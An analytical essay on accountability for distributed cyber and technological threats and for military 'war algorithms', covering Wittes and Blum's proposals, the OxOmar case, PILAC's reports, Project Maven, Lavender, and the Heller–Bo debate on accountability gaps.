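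The first proposal, as Kathryn Urban describes it in her review for American University, would require firms that make or distribute computer, biological and robotic components to build in features that limit the harm from malicious or unsafe use, much as carmakers must install airbags. The comparison works well for accidents, but an attacker, unlike a driver, has a reason to disable a safety feature, and someone who prints a drone at home can leave it out.

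Suppliers can do more when an attacker needs something that is hard to make at home. Someone who wants to build a virus will often have to order DNA from a company, which can compare the order with the genes of known pathogens and check who the customer is. Wittes asked at the launch whether people have a right to manufacture DNA sequences. To encourage screening, the White House issued a framework in 2024 that told federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen their orders. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Conditions on federal grants do not bind buyers without grants, who are more likely to be attackers.

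The second proposal is liability for unsafe software. The terms that customers accept commonly disclaim the maker's responsibility for flaws, so the customer bears the loss although only the maker can repair the code. Wittes and Blum suggest standards that would divide the risk between makers and users. Dempsey writes in *Cybersecurity's Third Rail* that scholars and litigators had discussed software liability for decades before the Biden administration took it up in its 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy. The strategy itself created no liability, and DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) found many questions still open about what form liability should take. Legislators would have to decide, for instance, how careful a maker must be and how much of the blame belongs to a customer who ignores updates.

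The European Union has gone further with its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product. An injured person can therefore claim compensation for a defect without proving that the maker was careless. The directive gave member states until December 9, 2026, to put it into national law. Only individuals can claim under it, so a business that hackers shut down would need another legal basis to sue.

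Third, the book proposes that governments and companies share the work of defense. At a roundtable Blum convened at Harvard, participants including a retired general and a former secretary of the Navy suggested that the two sides exchange information about cyberthreats, though they acknowledged the risk to privacy. That risk depends mostly on what they exchange, since a company's customer records reveal far more about people than a sample of malicious code does.

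Wittes described a broader change in which governments regulate people indirectly through the companies they use. The companies may not cooperate. Wizner observed that after Snowden's leaks, technology firms had made their products harder for governments to access, and that the FBI director had publicly criticized Apple.

Urban thought the book relied too much on law and wanted more about agencies that already fight scattered enemies, such as the military's Cyber Command and the Treasury's financial crimes unit. That criticism is fair for American defenses, but an agency that finds an attacker in another country still needs some authority to act there.

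### OxOmar and the limits of jurisdiction

OxOmar, the hacker who posted Israelis' credit card details online, shows why that authority is hard to find. His group called for Israel's destruction, and Urban asks whether he was a war criminal, a terrorist or an illicit hacker. The answer determines whether the rules of war or those of policing apply. Blum argued in 2012 that weapons anyone can use from a distance would break down the distinctions between war and crime, domestic and international, and citizen and foreigner.

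At the launch, Blum compared OxOmar to a 16-year-old MIT student who hacks for fun, and asked whether the law should respond to their motives or only to what they did. Posting card numbers and disrupting websites falls far short of armed conflict, whatever the hacker hopes will happen to Israel. OxOmar looks like a criminal with political aims, so his case is a matter for the police.

The harder problem is deciding which country's police should act. Israel, Saudi Arabia and Mexico all had some claim to jurisdiction, but such a claim generally does not entitle a state to make arrests on another's territory. Israel could have charged OxOmar, but it would still have had no way to reach him, and it was not sure which government to ask.

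Such cases are not rare. Wittes led a Brookings study of "sextortion", in which someone uses sexual images to force a victim to produce more, and described the results in a 2017 speech. In *Cyber Sextortion and International Justice*, Wittes (2018) reports 78 cases with at least 1,400 identified victims, and thinks the true number of victims in those cases was probably closer to 6,500. About 16 percent of the cases crossed national borders. The team found only cases that had led to prosecution, almost all of them American, so the percentage is weak evidence about the world as a whole. It may well be too low, since cross-border cases take enormous effort to try.

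Wittes found that countries had no common definition of the crime, and that in many places it was not clearly illegal. He warned that without changes, many victims would have no remedy. His data support the book better than the OxOmar case does, because they show individuals seriously harming many people without an army and often without special skill. Most of the offenders tricked their victims on social media.

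### Acting alone or together

When word spread that OxOmar had died of an asthma attack, bloggers suspected the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Blum said she had no reason to think so, but she expected powerful states, not only the United States, to act alone across borders more often.

Much of the cross-border policing would be legal pressure. American law against supporting terrorism already reaches people all over the world. Blum also cited the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which bans bribes to foreign officials. She said a foreign company could fall under it by clearing one check through an American bank. Part of the motive was commercial, since French firms could once deduct bribes from their taxes while American firms were barred from paying them. She also listed surveillance abroad, abducting suspects to put them on trial and, at the extreme, targeted killings.

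This was a prediction rather than a recommendation. The American strikes on alleged drug boats match it in that a powerful state is killing suspects far from home. They fit the book's theory less well, because smuggling by boat is an old crime that depends little on new technology.

Galston was less troubled by the principle. He said that one state's right to defend itself has always limited another's sovereignty, and that the disagreement is over how serious a threat must be before another state may act against it. Nobody thinks the United States may bomb Chinese factories because their pollution drifts across the Pacific. But if each state decides for itself which threats are serious enough, the strongest states will set the threshold to suit themselves.

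To avoid a "Wild West", Blum wanted cooperation to grow alongside unilateral action. States would share intelligence and strategy, and sometimes let foreign police operate on their territory. She also raised the possibility of a multinational police force. Rich countries would help weak ones build institutions that can police their own people, which she presented as self-interest more than charity, because an attacker in a country without working police can now threaten people everywhere.

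Urban objected that the book never explains how international policing could move beyond "limited" or "liaison" bodies such as Interpol, which passes information and requests between national police forces but does not arrest anyone itself. Pringle thought that Wittes and Blum placed "undue faith" in international law and norms. Both criticisms are sound, because governments would have to agree on whom a multinational force could arrest, whose courts would try the suspects and who could overrule the force. Governments with a lot to hide would be less likely to agree.

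Helping weak states is more practical, but it works only where a government wants to stop attackers and can't. Saudi Arabia was not a failed state when OxOmar struck, and it had no diplomatic relations with Israel, so better police training would not have made it hand over one of its citizens.

The United Nations has since tried to make cooperation easier through a Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024 and opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It requires members to outlaw a common list of offenses, including hacking and the sharing of intimate images without consent, and to help one another collect electronic evidence. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect. The shared definitions would address part of Wittes's complaint about sextortion. But the convention leaves arrests to national police and does not create the kind of force Blum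 had in mind, so a hacker whose own government protects him would remain out of reach.

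## Who answers for algorithms used in war

OxOmar escaped punishment because no court could reach him. When an army's software picks out the wrong person, a court may easily be able to reach everyone involved, yet none of them may have committed a crime. In *War-Algorithm Accountability*, Lewis, Blum and Modirzadeh (2016) considered who should answer in such cases. Blum wrote the report and two short articles about it with Dustin Lewis, PILAC's research director, and Naz Modirzadeh, its founding director, so the report's positions belong to all three.

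### From autonomous weapons to war algorithms

Since 2014 governments had met each year in Geneva to discuss "lethal autonomous weapons systems" under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which members can add rules on particular weapons. But they could not agree on what an autonomous weapon system (AWS) was. According to the PILAC report, some meant an automated part of an existing weapon, and others meant a machine that could sense, learn and attack by itself. Lawyers can usually say which rules apply to a weapon without knowing how it works inside, but they need to know what kind of thing it is.

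The word "weapon" was also too narrow, because armies may use the same technology to guard prisoners, treat the wounded, gather intelligence or move supplies. Blum, Lewis and Modirzadeh (2016), in *Accountability for Algorithmic Autonomy in War*, list five goals that an advisory board had recently set for the Pentagon. One was a swarm of cheap machines that could overwhelm an enemy. The other four were software to suggest strategic options, detect intruders in networks of commercial devices, protect vehicles from cyberattack and plan air operations. A treaty on weapons might not cover any of these four, even though a flawed air plan can kill as many people as a faulty missile.

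The three therefore proposed the term "war algorithm" for an algorithm that meets three conditions. It must exist as computer code, which excludes a printed checklist that soldiers follow before opening fire. It must take effect through a constructed system, such as a turret, a missile system or a vehicle. It must also be capable of operating in relation to armed conflict. Lewis explains in Inverse's *War Algorithms Will Save Lives Unless They Kill Us All* that the system must both gather information and help make a choice, and that the algorithm counts even if nobody designed it for war. A self-driving car's software could therefore qualify.

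This definition is very broad. It covers the missile defenses that navies have used for decades and, read literally, the navigation app on a supply driver's phone. It avoids the argument over what counts as an autonomous weapon, but a government can't use it to decide which algorithms need rules. The three were worried about a narrower group of systems, those that can help make and carry out a decision without further human intervention, and especially those that learn. States could easily disagree about what counts as intervention, which would bring back part of the argument over autonomous weapons.

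### What learning systems change

Programmers write the rules for when an older missile defense system fires, but for a learning system they write a procedure that derives rules from examples. Often nobody can state the resulting rules. PILAC's report names four legal concepts that such systems seem to challenge: attribution, control, foreseeability and reconstructability.

Attribution means connecting an act to a person or a state. A learning system's behavior may depend on the people who collected and labeled its data, trained it and chose its settings, and many of them may work outside government. Control is a problem because a commander can switch the system on or off but may be unable to steer a particular choice. Foreseeability matters because the law often judges people by what they knew or should have expected, and software that worked well on video from one city may fail in another.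 Reconstructability means that investigators can later work out what happened and why, which secrecy makes harder. Lewis and Sweeney (2025), in *Exercising Cognitive Agency*, describe a "double black box", in which military secrecy surrounds a technology that its programmers may struggle to explain.

Some of this is not new, since armies have always divided decisions among many people. Whether a decision can be reconstructed also depends partly on how the system is designed. Even if nobody can explain why a system produced an output, engineers can make it record the data it received, the output it produced and who acted on that output.

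### A label on a drone video

In April 2017 the Pentagon created an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven. Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum (2017) write in *The Pentagon's New Algorithmic-Warfare Team* that the team's first job was to help analysts get through drone video from Iraq and Syria. The team planned three 90-day phases. It would label data and obtain algorithms, find the computing power to run them, and then connect them to existing intelligence projects.

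Although this was not a weapon, its labels might affect whom soldiers attacked. The United States was fighting the Islamic State in both countries, and under IHL a person's status largely determines whether soldiers may attack him. The person on the screen might be a combatant, a civilian, a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities, or a medic. Lewis and colleagues add that labels might influence judgments of "hostile intent", which affect when American troops may open fire. They acknowledge that human analysts find these judgments hard too. But armies know how to train people and examine their decisions afterwards, and it was unclear what either would mean for an algorithm.

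Suppose the software labels a farmer's tool as a rifle. An analyst accepts the label, a commander concludes that the man is carrying weapons to an attack, and a drone kills him. Under the Israeli court's 2006 test, he would have lost his protection as a civilian if the rifle had been real, so the wrong label led the commander to treat a civilian as a target.

### Three routes to accountability

The report defines accountability as a duty to answer for the exercise of power over an algorithm's design, development or use. PILAC adapted its three routes to accountability from work on holding international organizations to account.

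The first is state responsibility. Whoever brings a claim has to identify a rule of international law, show that an act or omission broke it, attribute that conduct to a state, and address any excuse the state offers. If the claim succeeds, the state owes a remedy, such as compensation.

In the farmer's case, attribution is fairly easy because the analyst and the commander both serve in the American armed forces. A breach is harder to show, since killing a civilian by mistake does not always break the law. The claimant would have to show something more, for example that the attackers failed to take feasible steps to check who he was. The claim would be strong if they knew that the software mislabeled one tool in five and relied on it anyway, but much weaker if the software made fewer mistakes than experienced analysts. Somebody also has to bring the claim, usually another government, which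 needs access to classified evidence and a court that can hear the case. The PILAC report takes states' refusal in 2015 to create a new forum on compliance with IHL as a sign of how little they want anyone to examine their conduct.

The second route is the criminal responsibility of individuals. Prosecutors must prove that a person committed an international crime, such as a war crime, and that no justification or excuse applies. A court can then sentence that person. The judges at Nuremberg said that such crimes "are committed by men, not by abstract entities". The PILAC report discusses whether that principle can still be applied to systems whose control is spread among many people and machines.

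Criminal law is hard to apply to the farmer's death. Deliberately attacking a civilian is a war crime, but the commander thought he was attacking a fighter. The analyst may have been careless, but carelessness is usually not enough for criminal liability. The programmer may have finished work months earlier and never heard of the strike. If one of them had known that the label was false, the case would be simple, and the algorithm would hardly matter.

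A court could also punish the wrong person. "War-Algorithm Accountability" cites the researcher M. C. Elish, who calls the human in an automated system a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and the nearest operator may absorb the blame when a whole system fails. The analyst who clicked "accept" would be the obvious person to blame.

The third route, which the report calls scrutiny governance, covers monitoring, review and regulation that do not depend on proving anyone legally liable. Examples include independent monitors, codes of conduct, software that others can audit, and self-regulation among technologists. For the drone project, reviewers could introduce checks that might have kept the farmer alive. They could measure how often the software mistakes tools for rifles before anyone uses it in a war, require it to show analysts how uncertain a label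 is, and compare old labels with what investigators later learn on the ground.

But scrutiny does not compensate his family or punish anyone. It also often depends on the cooperation of the people under review, who may keep the findings secret, as Israel does with its reviews of targeted killings. Pressure from technologists has limits too. After employees protested in 2018, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies.

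### Beyond banning or regulating

Much of the public debate in 2016 was between people who wanted to ban autonomous weapons and people who wanted to regulate them. An international campaign for a ban had begun in April 2013. Its supporters argued that such weapons could never comply with international humanitarian law (IHL) and that machines should not decide to kill. Their opponents replied that IHL already governs every weapon, that states would never agree to a ban, and that a ban might block useful technology.

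The three thought this division too simple. Many people belonged to neither side, and neither side could say exactly what it wanted to ban or regulate. The PILAC report also found no rule of customary international law specific to AWS. Such a rule binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law. More than two dozen states had endorsed "meaningful human control" over such weapons, but they had not agreed on what the phrase meant.

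The three thought IHL and international criminal law already dealt with many of the concerns about AWS but might not deal with all of them. It was not clear, for instance, whether an algorithm could apply the presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, or assess whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Even where the law seemed adequate, the PILAC report found that states and individuals rarely have to answer for breaking it. So the three recommended using informal methods alongside the courts.

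Their account of the problem is stronger than their proposed solution. A government that refuses to let a court examine its strikes has little reason to let an independent monitor do so. Scrutiny within the military is more realistic, because commanders also want software that works, and they can test it without another state's consent.

In *War-Algorithm Accountability*, a review that shares the report's title, the law professor Kenneth Anderson (2016) called the report "an important, original intervention" and broadly agreed with its approach. He suspected that he disagreed with it about how concepts of accountability could bridge the gap between humans and machines, but he withheld detailed criticism.

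### Is the accountability gap real?

The accountability gap is the alleged situation in which an autonomous system does unlawful harm and no person or state can be held responsible for it. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), an early and influential statement of the problem, argues that operators, commanders, programmers and manufacturers would all probably escape criminal and civil liability for the harm that fully autonomous weapons cause.

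Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor in Copenhagen who advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court on war crimes, disagrees with critics of autonomous weapons. In *The Concept of "The Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that they compare machines with an idealized soldier who sees accurately and never panics. Real soldiers are biased, tired and afraid, and he expects machines eventually to comply with IHL better than soldiers do.

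Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, replied to him in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025). As she explains his view, a soldier who sincerely mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy tank commits no crime either, so the gaps that AWS create should worry us only if they are "larger than the ones that currently exist when states use only human soldiers".

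Bo agrees that the gap exists today but says no one has to accept it. She argues that armies often use the word "mistake" to hide failures of the whole system. The person who estimates casualties blames pressure from the commander, the commander blames the intelligence, and each can feel innocent. AI adds more people and steps to that chain.

She also objects to comparing humans with machines at all, because armies mostly use them together. Her main example is Lavender, an Israeli system that proposed people in Gaza as targets. A source told +972 Magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each one before authorizing a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. A human made the final decision but relied mostly on the software's analysis.

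Bo expects the law to change. Today, prosecutors must often prove that someone intended the harm. If people mostly supervise machines, prosecutors will have to focus on failures to supervise and on risks that people knowingly took. Courts will also have to ask what a developer or user could have foreseen, which may be impossible to establish for an opaque system. This is still speculative, since nobody had prosecuted a war crime involving autonomous weapons or other AI targeting systems when she wrote. In some aviation cases, people blamed the pilots even as automation took over more of the flying, which supports Elish's warning.

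Heller (2025) answered much of this in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, but did not return to the accountability gap. He agreed that Lavender was a serious cause for concern. He said that whether such systems help or hinder soldiers is an empirical question. People trust machines too much when they are wrong, but also ignore them when they are right. He would require a state that wants to use an autonomous weapon to prove that the weapon complies with IHL at least as well as soldiers do in the same kind of fighting. He thought machines might soon pass that test in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities.

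Heller also argued that much of IHL has a "machine logic" because it relies on visible distinctions, such as whether a soldier has raised his hands. This argument is convincing for tanks and white flags, but less so for excessive harm to civilians, which no camera can detect. He also accepts that some cases of direct participation in hostilities need human judgment.

Heller is right that an accountability gap is not a reason to prefer a method of war that kills more civilians. But the number of strikes matters as well as the error rate. Suppose analysts working by hand approve 100 strikes and get 10 wrong, while analysts using software approve 1,000 and get 50 wrong. The error rate has halved, but there are five times as many mistakes, and perhaps nobody has to answer for them. Heller wants as few civilian casualties as possible, so he would have to count that as a loss unless the extra strikes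 saved more civilians than they killed. Bo's point about the speed and scale of AI targeting is therefore stronger than her objection to the comparison.

Commanders can already be guilty if they fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) proposes that judges extend this doctrine by recognizing AI systems as "digital subordinates", as an alternative to the strict liability that others have advocated. This would at least direct attention to the person who chose to rely on the system. But a human subordinate can commit a crime because he has intentions, and software presumably has none. Judges would have to decide what counts as a digital subordinate's crime, and what a commander should have known about a system that its makers can't fully predict.

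### PILAC's later research

PILAC continued this work, mainly through Lewis and Modirzadeh. In 2018, Hwang's *AI Initiative Supporting Independent Analysis on the Algorithms of War* announced a two-year grant of $280,000 for the pair to compare how different countries design and use war algorithms, and to explore how armies could test them against international law. Lewis was the sole author of *Three Pathways to Secure Greater Respect for International Law concerning War Algorithms* (2020), which discusses people's growing dependence on such systems.

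The January 2025 paper by Lewis and Hannah Sweeney, a graduate researcher, goes further than the 2016 report. It deals with the duties of states rather than the crimes of individuals. Lewis and Sweeney argue that, under existing IHL, only humans can carry out a state's obligations, and they must exercise "cognitive agency" when they do so. They use the term to mean that a person with authority to act for the state must consciously and deliberately do the thinking that the obligation demands. One of their examples is the judgment that an attack is proportionate.

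This means the law can apply earlier. A prosecutor looks for a guilty person after a civilian has died, but Lewis and Sweeney think a state may already be failing in its duty when it relies on software for the required thinking, even if the software is right. The soldier who spent 20 seconds checking that a target was male would have trouble meeting their standard.

Lewis and Sweeney's main evidence is that states could act only through people when they developed these rules. That shows what the drafters assumed, but it doesn't prove that they meant to forbid anything else, and Lewis and Sweeney repeatedly say "arguably". They don't set a general limit on how far a person may rely on AI. They leave that to be worked out for each obligation and ask states to declare their positions.

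Lewis has since taken up the more practical problem of how to review the legality of weapons when their development, acquisition and modification are decentralized. In April 2026 he joined a Red Cross meeting on the subject in Kyiv. A ministry can review a missile before buying it in bulk, but it is much harder to review a drone whose software a front-line unit may have changed the night before.

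### What states have agreed

CCW members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons in December 2016, a few months after the PILAC report appeared. In 2023 they told the group to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in 2026. The group has to work by consensus, so any one member can block a result. In the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, states voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 for further consultations. Russia was one of the three against. At the end of 2026, no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force.

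The United States and China have discussed the question separately. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. In China's account, described in Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", but there was no specific commitment on military decisions.

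Even a written version of Bessent's wording would leave the hardest question open, because the soldier who approved Lavender's targets in 20 seconds each was involved in every decision.
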